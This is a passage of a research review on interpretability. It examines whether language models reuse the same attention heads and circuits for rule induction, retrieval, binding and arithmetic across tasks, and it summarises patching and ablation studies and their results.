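Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (also listed on the ICML website as *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*), made such an intervention in three smaller models. Wessel mainly asked what changes inside a model as the prompt gains examples. The model might use new heads, or the same heads might have a stronger effect.

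In Gemma 2-2B, accuracy on ABA prompts was 17% with one example, and accuracy across both rules reached 99% with ten. Each time the number of examples increased, at least four of the top five symbolic induction heads and at least four of the top five retrieval heads stayed the same. Random selection would give an overlap of about 0.12 heads on average. The strongest symbolic induction head's score on ABB prompts rose from 0.9 to 7.4. The pattern was similar in Llama 3.1-8B, but the ranking of heads was less stable in Qwen 3-4B.

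Wessel calculated these scores only on prompts that the model answered correctly. With one example, the scores therefore describe only the minority of ABA prompts that Gemma got right, and they can't show what went wrong on the others. The patching experiments are more informative about those failures. Wessel saved the outputs of all three kinds of head from a run with ten examples and put them into a run with one example and the same query. Accuracy on ABA prompts rose from 17% to 88%.

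Some of this gain may come from the patch transferring the answer itself, since both prompts had the same answer and patching the retrieval heads alone raised accuracy to 67%. Wessel argues that transferring the answer would have raised accuracy to 99%, the level the model reaches with ten examples. This argument isn't conclusive, because a patch could transfer an answer imperfectly.

A cleaner test patches only the symbolic induction heads and uses a donor prompt that has the same rule but no tokens in common with the target. Such a donor can't supply the answer, because it doesn't contain it. These are the accuracies on ABA prompts with one example:

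| Model | No patch | Donor with the same tokens | Donor with no shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% |

These results are the best evidence that models use an abstract code for the rule. In Llama, these heads seem to pass on only the rule. In Gemma and Qwen, the donor with different tokens gave about 69% and 52% of the gain, respectively, so the heads also carry information tied to particular tokens.

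Wessel also patched prompts with no examples, such as "ks ^ ixe ^". These have no right answer, because nothing indicates the rule. When Wessel replaced the outputs of 16 of Gemma's 208 heads with their outputs from an ABA prompt, the model gave the first item 56% of the time. With outputs from an ABB prompt, it gave the second item 73% of the time. Adding a single vector that encoded the rule, averaged over many prompts and scaled up, worked better for ABA, producing the first item 86% of the time. Switching off the retrieval heads cut this to 13%, so turning the rule into a token still depends on retrieval.

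Wessel concludes that the circuit is in the weights before the model receives any examples. In one sense this must be true, because a prompt can't change the weights. The more informative finding is that the later stages work as soon as they receive a strong enough signal, even in prompts where the model would normally fail. At least for this rule, a weak result with one example doesn't mean the model lacks the necessary operations.

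### When symbols have no fixed meaning

To complete an ABA or ABB pattern, the model only has to copy one symbol from the current line. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, set a harder task, in which the model has to work out how symbols combine. They used mathematical groups, which are sets of elements with an operation that combines any two of them into a third and obeys certain laws. Adding hours on a clock is an example. If a clock has three hours, and "a" stands for 0, "b" for 1 and "c" for 2, then "bc=a", because 1 plus 2 brings the hand back to 0.

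Todd and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on long lists of such facts. Each list assigned the symbols to elements anew, so "a" might mean 0 in one list and 2 in the next. The model could not store any meaning for "a" in its weights and had to infer everything from the list. Their main model had four layers. They tested it on lists built so that a particular strategy would give the answer:

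| Strategy | Facts in the list | Question and answer | Accuracy with 50 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the same fact | bc=a | bc=a | 100% |
| Copy the fact with its order reversed | cb=a | bc=a | 98% |
| Recognise the element that changes nothing | ab=b | ac=c | 99% |
| Eliminate impossible answers | ba=b, bb=c | bc=a | 97% |
| Chain several facts | bb=c, cb=a, ab=b | cc=b | 60% |

The facts here use the three-hour clock as an example. Elimination works because, in a group, combining "b" with different elements must give different results. If combining "b" with two of the elements gives "b" and "c", combining it with the third must give "a".

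One head in the last layer does both kinds of copying. It attends to the earlier fact and promotes its answer, even when that fact has the symbols reversed and gives the wrong result because order matters in that group. When a question includes the identity, the element that changes nothing, a second head promotes both symbols in the question and the copying head suppresses the identity, which leaves the other symbol as the answer.

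For elimination, Todd and colleagues found one subspace that represents which symbols belong to the same group, and another that represents which answers the facts have ruled out. When they took the first from one list and the second from another, the model gave the answer that this combination predicts. When they intervened on the first subspace, the prediction was right 99.8% of the time.

For this task, a model needs substantially more than retrieval and binding. Copying a fact is clearly retrieval, and keeping track of which symbols belong together is at least similar to binding. Ruling out answers, or elimination, is different because it uses attention to find the relevant facts but then lowers the probability of what it finds. Todd and colleagues estimated how much each strategy could explain when neither the fact nor its reverse was in the list. Averaged over lists of different lengths,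 recognising the identity could solve 29% of these questions and elimination another 39%. The model got 87% right.

The model was nearly perfect on groups of eight elements that it had not seen in training. It also did fairly well on semigroups, which only have to satisfy the law that makes chaining possible, and this is a little surprising because chaining was its weakest strategy. It did worse on quasigroups, where elimination still works but there may be no identity, and it failed on magmas, where the operation can follow any table. Failure on magmas is unavoidable in this test because, without laws, the list doesn't determine any answer that it doesn't already contain.

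These results show that a transformer can learn to handle symbols that have no fixed meaning, and can generalize to new groups that obey the same laws. They don't show that large language models work this way, because Todd and colleagues trained their model only on this task and constantly reassigned the symbols, which forced it to use the context.

### Templates with slots

*Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning and emergence* (Swaminathan, Dedieu and colleagues, 2023) presents an early explicit theory of how a model applies known structure to new symbols. In this theory, in-context learning relies on templates with slots, which the model learns during training. Given a prompt, the model retrieves the template that fits and binds the prompt's new tokens to the slots.

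They demonstrated this in a model that is much easier to inspect than a transformer. It has a network of hidden states, and each token corresponds to several of them, one for each kind of context. The word "bank", for instance, has different states in "river bank" and "bank robber". A path through the states can serve as a template. For reversing a list of five items, the path goes through an opening bracket, slots 1 to 5, a closing bracket, and then slots 5 to 1.

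Suppose the slots produced A, B, C, D and E in training, and the prompt contains "[ K M N P R ]". The brackets match the template and serve as anchors, but the letters differ from the ones the template predicts. The model keeps the path and changes only which token each slot produces, which Swaminathan and colleagues call rebinding. Slot 1 now gives K, slot 2 gives M, and so on, so following the rest of the path produces "R P N M K".

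The model was trained on 13 operations on lists and matrices, including reversing a list and shifting its items by one place. It was then tested on tokens absent from training, and some prompts gave only one worked example. With enough hidden states, the model could identify the operation and apply it to the new tokens. Without rebinding, it could not even select the right template. In one case, the prompt's layout was compatible with reversing, shifting forwards and shifting backwards. The model could choose between them because only the correct template allowed each slot to keep the same token in both the input and the output.

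Swaminathan and colleagues only conjectured how a transformer might do the same. They suggested that its layers contain many templates, which mix position and content, and that the template that best fits the prompt determines which content is passed on. Later findings support the emphasis on position. In Yang and colleagues' circuit, an item's position in its line determines where the symbolic induction heads attend, and the circuit uses the token itself only at the end.

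Binding works differently, however. The 2023 model assigns a token to a slot after a prediction has failed, whereas the heads in Llama appear to assign roles directly, by comparing the tokens in a line. The growing signal that Wessel found only weakly supports the idea that further examples help to select a template, because it would fit almost any theory in which examples provide evidence about the rule.

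### Is a stored template dedicated machinery?

After training, the hidden states of Swaminathan and colleagues' model formed 13 loosely connected clusters, one for each operation. The cluster for reversing lists works with any tokens but contributes little to the other operations. All 13 operations share the same procedure for binding new tokens to slots. The theory therefore supports the premise that models have operations defined over roles, but largely contradicts the premise that different tasks use the same operations.

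A stored template can explain success with new tokens, but not with a new rule, because a new rule has no template. Swaminathan and colleagues saw this limit in a separate test with familiar tokens, where their model failed on prompts whose hidden structure had not occurred in training. Earlier work had found the same failure in a transformer. Todd and colleagues' model succeeded on new groups, so a transformer doesn't always need a template for each structure, although one could call the laws that all groups share a very general template.

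*Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that even a two-layer transformer can learn an abstract template and use it to produce correct output. In Yang and colleagues' 70-billion-weight model, the ABA and ABB rules evidently share much of their circuit, especially the retrieval stage. The correlation between heads' scores on ABA prompts and their scores on ABB prompts was 0.49 for symbol abstraction heads, 0.54 for symbolic induction heads and 0.83 for retrieval heads. If the model had a separate template for each rule, and each template used its own heads, these correlations should be weak.

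The picture is more mixed for less similar rules. Yang and colleagues found the same three stages in two other tasks. One used letter strings, where "[i j k]" becomes "[i j l]" because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. The other used word pairs, such as "courageous : brave" for synonyms and "fearful : brave" for opposites. The table shows how strongly the scores of individual heads correlated between tasks:

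| Heads | ABA/ABB and letter strings | ABA/ABB and word pairs | Letter strings and word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Retrieval | 0.43 | −0.10 | −0.05 |

The low values for retrieval heads in the word task make sense because the answer normally isn't in the prompt, so there is nothing to copy. The correlation of −0.63 between synonyms and opposites for symbolic induction heads is harder to reconcile with a general rule-following circuit, and makes the two relations look more like separate templates.

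Wessel compared the ABA and ABB rules with letter strings in Gemma 2-2B and found a similar division of labour. The same symbolic induction head and the same retrieval head were the strongest in both tasks, but the leading symbol abstraction heads were different. That would make sense if the first stage depends on the relation involved, because detecting that two tokens are the same is a different problem from detecting that one letter follows another in the alphabet. Predicting a role and fetching the matching item can work the same way in both tasks.

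Unlike ABA rules, the letter strings also require the model to change a letter to the next or previous one in the alphabet. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the MLP blocks had most of their effect after the retrieval heads had acted, which suggests that the model fetches a letter from the current string before changing it. The model learns the alphabet in training, and without that knowledge it could not follow the rule, however well it handled roles.

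On this evidence, the circuit is more general than a set of stored templates, but less general than a mechanism that could apply any rule. ABA and ABB are simple patterns, and ordinary text contains so much repetition that training may have prepared models for both. A stronger test would ablate the heads found with these two rules while the model completes longer patterns, such as ABCDB. This should impair performance if the heads are part of a general procedure for predicting a role and fetching its token, but not if they implement separate templates for short patterns.

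## Whether different tasks use the same components

Nonsense tokens and letter strings both involve short patterns, so some overlap between their circuits is not very surprising. For the reuse claim to hold, the same components must also serve tasks that look quite different. In 2023, Merullo and colleagues reported an early example in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads in 24 layers.

"Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models" compared the Mary-and-John task with one called Colored Objects. Each Colored Objects prompt contains a worked example and then a new case. The new case might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, followed by a question about the pencil's colour. The two tasks have different subject matter and grammar, but both require the model to detect that a word has occurred before and use this to choose which of several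 candidates to copy.

Path patching, working backwards from the logits, gave these circuits:

| Step | Mary and John | Coloured objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the repetition | Heads match the second "John" with the first | Mostly the same heads match "pencil" in the question with "pencil" in the list |
| Pass the result on | Inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from "John" | Content gatherer heads bring "pencil" to the end of the prompt, which steers the mover heads towards its colour |
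| Copy | Mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it | Mostly the same mover heads attend to the colours and copy one |

Merullo and colleagues tested the role of the content gatherers by stopping these heads from attending to the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, about what guessing among the three colours would give. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers had no effect.

In total, 32 heads were in at least one of the two circuits, and 25 were in both. The Mary-and-John circuit also had three inhibition heads and a negative mover head, which lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, while the other circuit also had the three content gatherers. Two random sets of 29 and 28 heads, drawn from the model's 384, would share only about $29\times 28/384\approx 2$. The comparison covered only attention heads, so general-purpose MLP blocks cannot explain the overlap.

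Two control tasks had much less in common with this pair. In one, the model had to supply a later year to complete a sentence about a war that began in 1732. Three of the 18 components in its circuit were also in the Mary-and-John circuit, and four were in the coloured-objects circuit. In the other, the model had to complete "The capital of France is". Four of the 16 components in its circuit were in both of the other circuits, and all four were mover heads. They attend to "France" and promote "Paris", which the prompt does not contain. Mover heads therefore extract facts that MLP blocks have added at the position they attend to, as well as copying from the prompt.

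Two different tasks probably can't share much more than 25 out of 32, because Merullo and colleagues chose the second task for its resemblance to the first. In GPT-2 XL, the two tasks had none of their ten leading heads in common, but five of the leading heads from the Mary-and-John task still acted as mover or negative mover heads in both. A larger model may have many heads that can copy, with different ones mattering most in different tasks. The tasks would then share an algorithm but rely mainly on different heads to carry it out.

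### A repair that the model does not make

GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the coloured-objects questions correctly. It always named one of the three colours in the new case, so its errors came from choosing the wrong one. Inhibition heads solve this problem when the model has to choose between names. In the colour task they were active but didn't help, because they spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the worked example. The negative mover head attended mostly to the first token of the prompt, which usually means a head is idle.

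Merullo and colleagues then forced these four heads to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head gave 78.1%.

The result for the inhibition heads is more informative than the result for the negative mover head. The negative mover head directly lowers the logits of the wrong colours, so it would help regardless of what the rest of the circuit did. The inhibition heads work mainly through the mover heads, which now attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer. The connection between inhibition heads and mover heads therefore works for colours much as it does for names, which supports the premise that models have operations defined over roles.

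But the repair depended on the researchers identifying the two wrong candidates out of three, which amounts to giving the answer. The model did not reuse the components this way on its own. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the timing may be wrong. The content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so information about which object the question concerns may arrive too late for the inhibition heads to use. If so, a model can have a suitable component for a task and still fail because the component doesn't receive the right input at the right layer.

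Other researchers have found overlap among more closely related tasks. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2024) found that similar sequence-continuation tasks rely on a shared sub-circuit. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) found overlapping circuits for similar string operations and combined circuits to represent more complex operations. Li and Subramani object that none of this work distinguishes a shared algorithm from general infrastructure.

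### Ablating the wrong circuit

To tell these apart, Li and Subramani included tasks with little in common. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, evaluating true-or-false expressions, the Mary-and-John task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects (CopyColors), and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They used five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 4 billion weights.

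For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated the importance of every component and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components that they had kept for at least half of its prompts. They then ablated each circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy that task $A$ loses when the circuit for task $B$ is missing, the specificity gap is

$$\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

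or the damage from ablating the task's own circuit minus the average damage from ablating the other five. They repeated the experiment with circuits of individual MLP neurons, which are single entries in the long vector inside an MLP block. They also used two methods of estimating importance, EAP-IG and RelP.

| Units in the circuit | Method | Median share of a prompt's own circuit that is also in the task circuit | Average specificity gap (percentage points) |
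|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Ablating another task's component-level circuit hurt a task about as much as ablating its own. Neuron-level circuits were much more task-specific, but few neurons recurred from one prompt to the next. Replacing outputs with averages instead of zeros gave similar gaps between the effects of ablating a task's own circuit and another task's.

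This is the strongest challenge to reading circuit overlap as evidence for shared retrieval, but the component result is less striking than it looks in some of the models. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and EAP-IG filled its 10% circuits, which have room for 24 components, almost entirely with MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, whatever the tasks. We would also expect a model to fail at nearly any task without most of its MLP blocks. The low specificity in this model is therefore poor evidence about whether attention heads are specific to a task.

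Ablating a RelP circuit removed, on average, only 11% more of the model's original accuracy than ablating random components of the same types. Since ablating random components does nearly as much damage, it is not surprising that ablating another task's circuit does too.

Llama-3.2-3B allows a better comparison, because it has 672 heads and 28 MLP blocks. Based on the paper's component counts, an average EAP-IG circuit in this model contains about 38 heads and 20 MLP blocks, and two tasks share about 30 components. Two random circuits with the same numbers of each would share about $38^2/672\approx 2$ heads and $20^2/28\approx 14$ MLP blocks, or 16 components in total. Two circuits can share at most 20 MLP blocks, so at least about 10 of the 30 shared components must be heads. That is well above the 2 expected by chance, even allowing for some clustering of important heads in the same layers.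 Pairs of tasks therefore do seem to share heads in this model, including pairs of largely unrelated tasks.

### The components that all six tasks share

Only 17 components were in all six of the EAP-IG circuits for Llama-3.2-3B, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Li and Subramani examined the other three, which are attention heads, on 16 prompts from each task. They measured where each head attended from the last position:

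| Head | First token of the text | Body of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 10 | 76% | 10% |
| Layer 9, head 21 | 42% | 39% |
| Layer 15, head 18 | 14% | 74% |

The first of these is an attention sink, which puts most of its attention on the first token. The third is the most interesting for the reuse claim because it attends to whatever the task is about. It put 34% of its attention on the digits in addition problems, 47% on the true and false values in logical expressions, and 47% on the names in the Mary-and-John task. It could be a general-purpose retrieval head, but its attention pattern does not show what it copies or how much the model's output depends on it, and Li and Subramani did not ablate it separately.

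They ablated the shared and unshared parts of each pair of circuits, this time using only components that had been important for every prompt of a task. For every task except addition, removing the shared part did the most damage. For most tasks, removing the components found only in that task's circuit harmed other tasks at least as much as the task itself, so these components did not appear to be specialized for that task.

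For addition, by contrast, removing the components found only in its circuit made the models lose 95% of their accuracy on that task and 25% on the others. This is good evidence that addition relies on components that the other five tasks need much less. These components may well do the calculation rather than any retrieval. In Llama-3.2-3B, the ordinary EAP-IG circuit for addition includes all 28 MLP blocks, whereas the other circuits include between 16 and 21. Dedicated components for arithmetic would be compatible with the fair version of the reuse claim, which allows for a model's ordinary processing as well as retrieval and binding.

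### Do retrieval tasks share more with each other?

Li and Subramani point out that the low specificity they found is a defect only if task circuits ought to be distinct. They offer the reuse claim as an example of how sharing components might be useful.

Their data do not support that example well. Only two of the six tasks, Mary-and-John and CopyColors, mainly require retrieving something stated in the prompt. Addition and logic require calculation, and the science questions require knowledge. A core that all six tasks need is therefore more likely to be general infrastructure than retrieval machinery. In one of the Gemma models, the EAP-IG circuits for logic and Mary-and-John were identical, and evaluating "true and false" is unlikely to be mostly retrieval.

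The two ARC tasks overlapped most, with Jaccard indices of 0.76 to 0.96. Under RelP, CopyColors also overlapped strongly with the ARC tasks, at 0.46 to 0.86, and all three tasks use a multiple-choice format. If the shared components did retrieval, the two retrieval tasks should overlap more with each other than with the other tasks, but Li and Subramani do not single out that pair.

The choice of altered prompts may explain some of this. For all three multiple-choice tasks, the altered prompt listed the same options in a different order, so the right letter changed but the right colour or scientific answer did not. Since patching detects only what differs between two prompts, the search would tend to find the components that link an answer to its letter and miss those that look up the object's colour. The overlap between CopyColors and ARC could therefore reflect shared binding of letters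 to options, or just a shared way of producing a letter. For the same reason, comparing CopyColors with the Mary-and-John task does not compare only their lookups.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* has more useful data, from three retrieval tasks and arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One retrieval task was to continue a repeated sequence of names, another was the Mary-and-John task, and the third was to say what a particular box contains. For each task, the paper took the most important 5% of the connections between components. It then tested the model on every task with only those connections intact. A score of 1 means that the circuit preserves the full model's preference for the right answer, and 0 means that it preserves none of it:

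| Circuit from | Tested on sequences | Tested on Mary and John | Tested on boxes | Tested on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.74 | 0.27 | −0.12 | 0.55 |
| Mary and John | 0.50 | 1.06 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Boxes | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Arithmetic | 0.34 | 0.04 | −0.17 | 0.92 |

Circuits from one retrieval task scored 0.24 on average when used for another retrieval task. When circuits were swapped between retrieval and arithmetic, in either direction, the average was 0.17. A simpler method of finding the circuits gave 0.21 and 0.11. The retrieval tasks share more with each other than with arithmetic, but the difference is small and inconsistent. For example, the sequence circuit scored twice as high on arithmetic as on the Mary-and-John task, and it was useless on the boxes task.

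These scores probably understate how many components the tasks share, because they compare the connections between components, and two tasks can connect the same components differently. In GPT-2 Medium, for example, inhibition heads direct the mover heads in one task, while content gatherers direct the same mover heads in the other. A comparison of connections would count those two routes as different.

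The opposite error is to assume that a circuit serving two tasks uses one mechanism for both, when it may contain two. The same paper reports a single circuit, found using an equal mixture of arithmetic and box prompts, that scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes. Only 28% of its connections were in both of the circuits found separately for each task, while 15% were only in the arithmetic circuit and 55% only in the box circuit.

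Selecting heads on one task and testing them on another avoids both problems. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, intervening on eight heads selected on report questions lowered accuracy on those questions by 15.2 percentage points. Intervening on heads selected on a repeated-symbols task lowered it by about half as much. These heads may help to weigh the evidence in both tasks, but they may only help to write "yes" or "no", since both sets of prompts asked for one of those answers. The second explanation is plausible because heads that Li and colleagues selected with one pair of answer words had much less influence on the model's preference between "cat" and "dog".

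### When the wording changes the circuit

Comparisons between tasks usually assume that each task has one circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested this by making 32 versions of its four tasks. The versions differed in length, wording, the kind of label they used, or the position of the item in question. The paper found a circuit for each version, then checked whether it also worked on other versions of the same task. The table combines the results for GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

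| Task | Pairs in which both circuits transferred | Only one transferred | Neither transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Mary and John | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |

A transfer counted as a failure if the borrowed circuit did worse than the version's own circuit by more than the variation expected from resampling the test prompts, typically about 6 percentage points. Some failures may therefore be small, but others were large. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits also overlapped less when their positions were farther apart, with a Jaccard index between 0.60 and 0.76 for neighbouring positions and 0.41 for the first and last.

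It makes sense that binding varies more than sequence copying. Models bind items in a list by a mixture of rank, stored names and pointers, and the mixture depends on an item's place in the list. A circuit that captures the mixture for the first box may leave out connections that matter for the last box. Exact copying requires nearly the same match wherever the sequence stops, so its circuit should vary less.

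One of the four failures in both directions for the Mary-and-John task came from replacing names with labels such as "Person X". Models were almost perfectly accurate with both names and labels, so they can handle the change even when the most important connections differ. If two versions of one task can differ this much, moderate differences between two tasks are weak evidence that each uses separate components. By contrast, Li and colleagues describe *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) as showing that models reuse components across variants of a prompt.

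### Arithmetic and language

Changing the notation of a task can also leave its circuit largely intact. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) compared ten tasks in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. Some tasks required arithmetic, in digits or in words, and others were grammatical, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet". Intermediate tasks separated the form of a problem from the work it required. In one, the model had to write out an expression like "2 * 1 + 3" in words without calculating it. In another, it had to return the main word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence, for example "students" for "many students study".

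The table gives some of the results for Qwen3-8B, using the top 2.5% of connections and the same kind of score as before:

| Circuit from | Tested on arithmetic in digits | Tested on arithmetic in words | Tested on writing out expressions | Tested on finding the main word | Tested on verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Arithmetic in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
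| Writing out expressions | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Finding the main word | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 1.13 |

The circuits for arithmetic written in digits and arithmetic written in words are almost interchangeable, which supports the idea that a circuit can depend on what a task requires and not just on the tokens it uses. The arithmetic circuits fail completely at verb agreement, consistent with Kisako and colleagues' conclusion that arithmetic and linguistic circuits are largely separate.

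The separation is less clear in the other direction, where the verb circuit scores 0.24 on arithmetic in digits, 40% of the score of arithmetic's own circuit. Nearly every task may need some of those connections. The grammatical tasks also don't all share one circuit, since the circuit for naming a category (roses are flowers) scores only 0.07 on verb agreement in the same model.

The transfer between writing out an expression and finding the main word is more relevant to the reuse claim. One task concerns arithmetic notation and the other grammar, but both require the model to select something from the prompt and return it, unchanged or converted. In four of the five models, the circuit from another task that worked best for finding the main word came from one of the two tasks that convert expressions between digits and words. Circuits from the three purely grammatical tasks contributed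 almost nothing. Shared retrieval would explain this pattern well.

One exception is a task in which Kisako and colleagues asked models which part of an expression to calculate first, so that the right answer for "6 + 2 * 5" was "2 * 5". This task also requires returning part of the prompt, but its circuit scored only 0.14 on finding the main word, and the circuit for finding the main word scored only 0.18 on the arithmetic task. Selecting by the rules of arithmetic may depend on different connections from selecting by the rules of grammar, even if some later step is the same. Kisako and colleagues caution that low overlap does not establish independence, because a few influential connections could support several tasks while making up only a small part of each circuit.

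### Heads, neurons and directions

Li and Subramani's neuron circuits are specific to their tasks, but their component circuits are not. The specificity of the neurons shows that tasks differ in how they process information at each position, though it gives little evidence about whether they retrieve that information in the same way. The neuron circuits contain only MLP neurons, and MLP blocks cannot move information between positions, so these circuits leave out the attention heads that do the retrieving. Ablating the neuron circuit for the Mary-and-John task did not reduce accuracy on that task at all, whereas ablating its component circuit did.

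The neurons involved may also vary between prompts because the content varies. A head that copies names can copy "Mary" in one prompt and "Tom" in the next, while different neurons may respond to each name. Li and Subramani found something like this in Gemma 2 2B, using features from sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of directions, with only a few active at a time. Removing the 256 features that recurred across Mary-and-John prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing the most important features for each prompt greatly reduced the probability of the right name. They concluded that the recurring features represent the template and that the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. Features were about as specific to tasks as neurons were, with gaps equal to 28.3% and 29.7% of the original accuracy.

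Two tasks that use the same component may not share an operation, because one component can do different things for different tasks. Models represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition, so an attention head might copy names along some directions and mark the start of a list along others. Ablating that head would harm tasks that rely on either function, even though those tasks share no operation.

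The method of scoring matters too. EAP-IG estimates the effect of patching component $c$ as

$$\hat e_c=\big(a_c(x')-a_c(x)\big)^{T}\,\bar g_c$$

where $a_c(x)$ and $a_c(x')$ are the component's outputs on the original and altered prompts. The vector $\bar g_c$ measures how sensitive the probability of the right answer is to small changes in that output, averaged over five points between the two prompts. Like ordinary patching, EAP-IG misses any component whose output is the same on both prompts. RelP multiplies a similar difference by a modified measure of sensitivity, and the resulting scores agree only weakly with those of EAP-IG (an average rank correlation of 0.36).

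Whether researchers find a common core across the six tasks depends partly on the method and the cut-off. Under EAP-IG, the circuits of two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, more than twice the average between the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task. When Li and Subramani counted only components that were important for every prompt, the overlap between tasks remained substantial under EAP-IG but almost vanished under RelP.

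There is evidence that particular tasks share heads, especially for the final copying step, but it does not establish that retrieval tasks in general use the same components. A finer test would look for shared directions within a component's output, which could show whether two tasks use the same information or only the same head. The transfer of binding IDs between tasks is one such test, and it gave a clearer positive result than any comparison of whole circuits.

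## Whether sharing explains success on new tasks

Even if two tasks use the same heads, this sharing may not explain why the model succeeds at a new task. The evidence on this varies in strength.

The weakest evidence is a correlation, where models or training stages that share more operations across tasks also do better on new tasks. A prediction is stronger evidence because researchers choose the measure of sharing before they see the results, so they can't pick one that happens to fit. But general difficulty could still affect both sharing and success. The strongest evidence is an intervention that changes which operations tasks share and thereby changes success on new tasks.

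Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, report a correlation between sharing attention heads across tasks and copying longer strings. They trained small transformers, with six layers of six heads, to copy strings of up to 16 characters. These models could not copy longer strings. Models that also learned a retrieval task, finding what followed an earlier piece of text in strings of up to 32 characters, often could. Learning to reverse strings did not help. To measure sharing, Cai and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average and recorded how much accuracy each task lost. In most cases, the two tasks relied on more similar heads at the points in training when copying extended further.

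Ablating heads can't lower accuracy on a task the model already fails. If Cai and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy on long strings, a task that the model failed on those strings would seem to rely on no heads, and the difference between the tasks would be a result of the failure rather than its cause. Changing the partner task does intervene on training, but it changes what the model learns as well as what the tasks share.

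Other correlations are weak or absent. *Discursive Circuits* (2025) compared circuits for 13 relations between pieces of text and found no correlation (−0.007) between how much two circuits overlapped and how well one did the other's job. Between two different schemes for labelling such relations, the correlation was 0.44. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compared eight small models and found no significant correlation between the strength of their induction heads and how much they gained from context. Neither null result is very informative, because the circuits all overlapped to a similar degree and all eight models had strong induction heads.

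### Arithmetic in digits and in words

The best test of whether sharing predicts success uses arithmetic. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, on 2,000 addition and subtraction problems. Each problem appeared after one worked example, in digits ("44 + 22 =") and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits but much lower in words.

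They fixed a reference circuit using only the problems in digits. For each problem $x$, they made a partner $x'$ with the signs flipped, such as "44 − 22 =", and recorded the model's own answers $\hat y$ and $\hat y'$, whether right or wrong. Using the correct answers instead would have located the neurons that could produce them, which may not be the ones the model was using. The model's preference on a prompt $z$ is

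$$m(z)=\log P(\hat y\mid z)-\log P(\hat y'\mid z)$$

They rescaled this to a measure $M$ that is 1 on the original problem and 0 on its partner. They then estimated the contribution of each MLP neuron at the last position, much as EAP-IG does for components. The score $s_i$ of neuron $i$ is the difference in its activation between the two prompts, multiplied by how sensitive $M$ is to that activation on the partner prompt. The numeric circuit $S$ is the 1% of neurons with the highest average scores. They measured how much the model uses this circuit on a problem written in words by adding up the circuit's neuron scores on that problem, $\sum_{i\in S}s_i$, which they call the loading.

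| | English | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy | 36.4% | 17.9% | 6.8% |
| Average overlap with the numeric circuit (Jaccard) | 0.145 | 0.078 | 0.069 |
| Correlation across models between overlap and accuracy | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Median correlation across problems between loading and a correct answer | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Models with a significant correlation across problems | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 | 9 of 13 |

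Even the Italian circuits overlap far more than two random sets of 1% of the neurons, which would have a Jaccard index of about 0.005. Loading predicts failure better than success, since models almost always answered wrongly when it was low but could answer correctly or wrongly when it was high.

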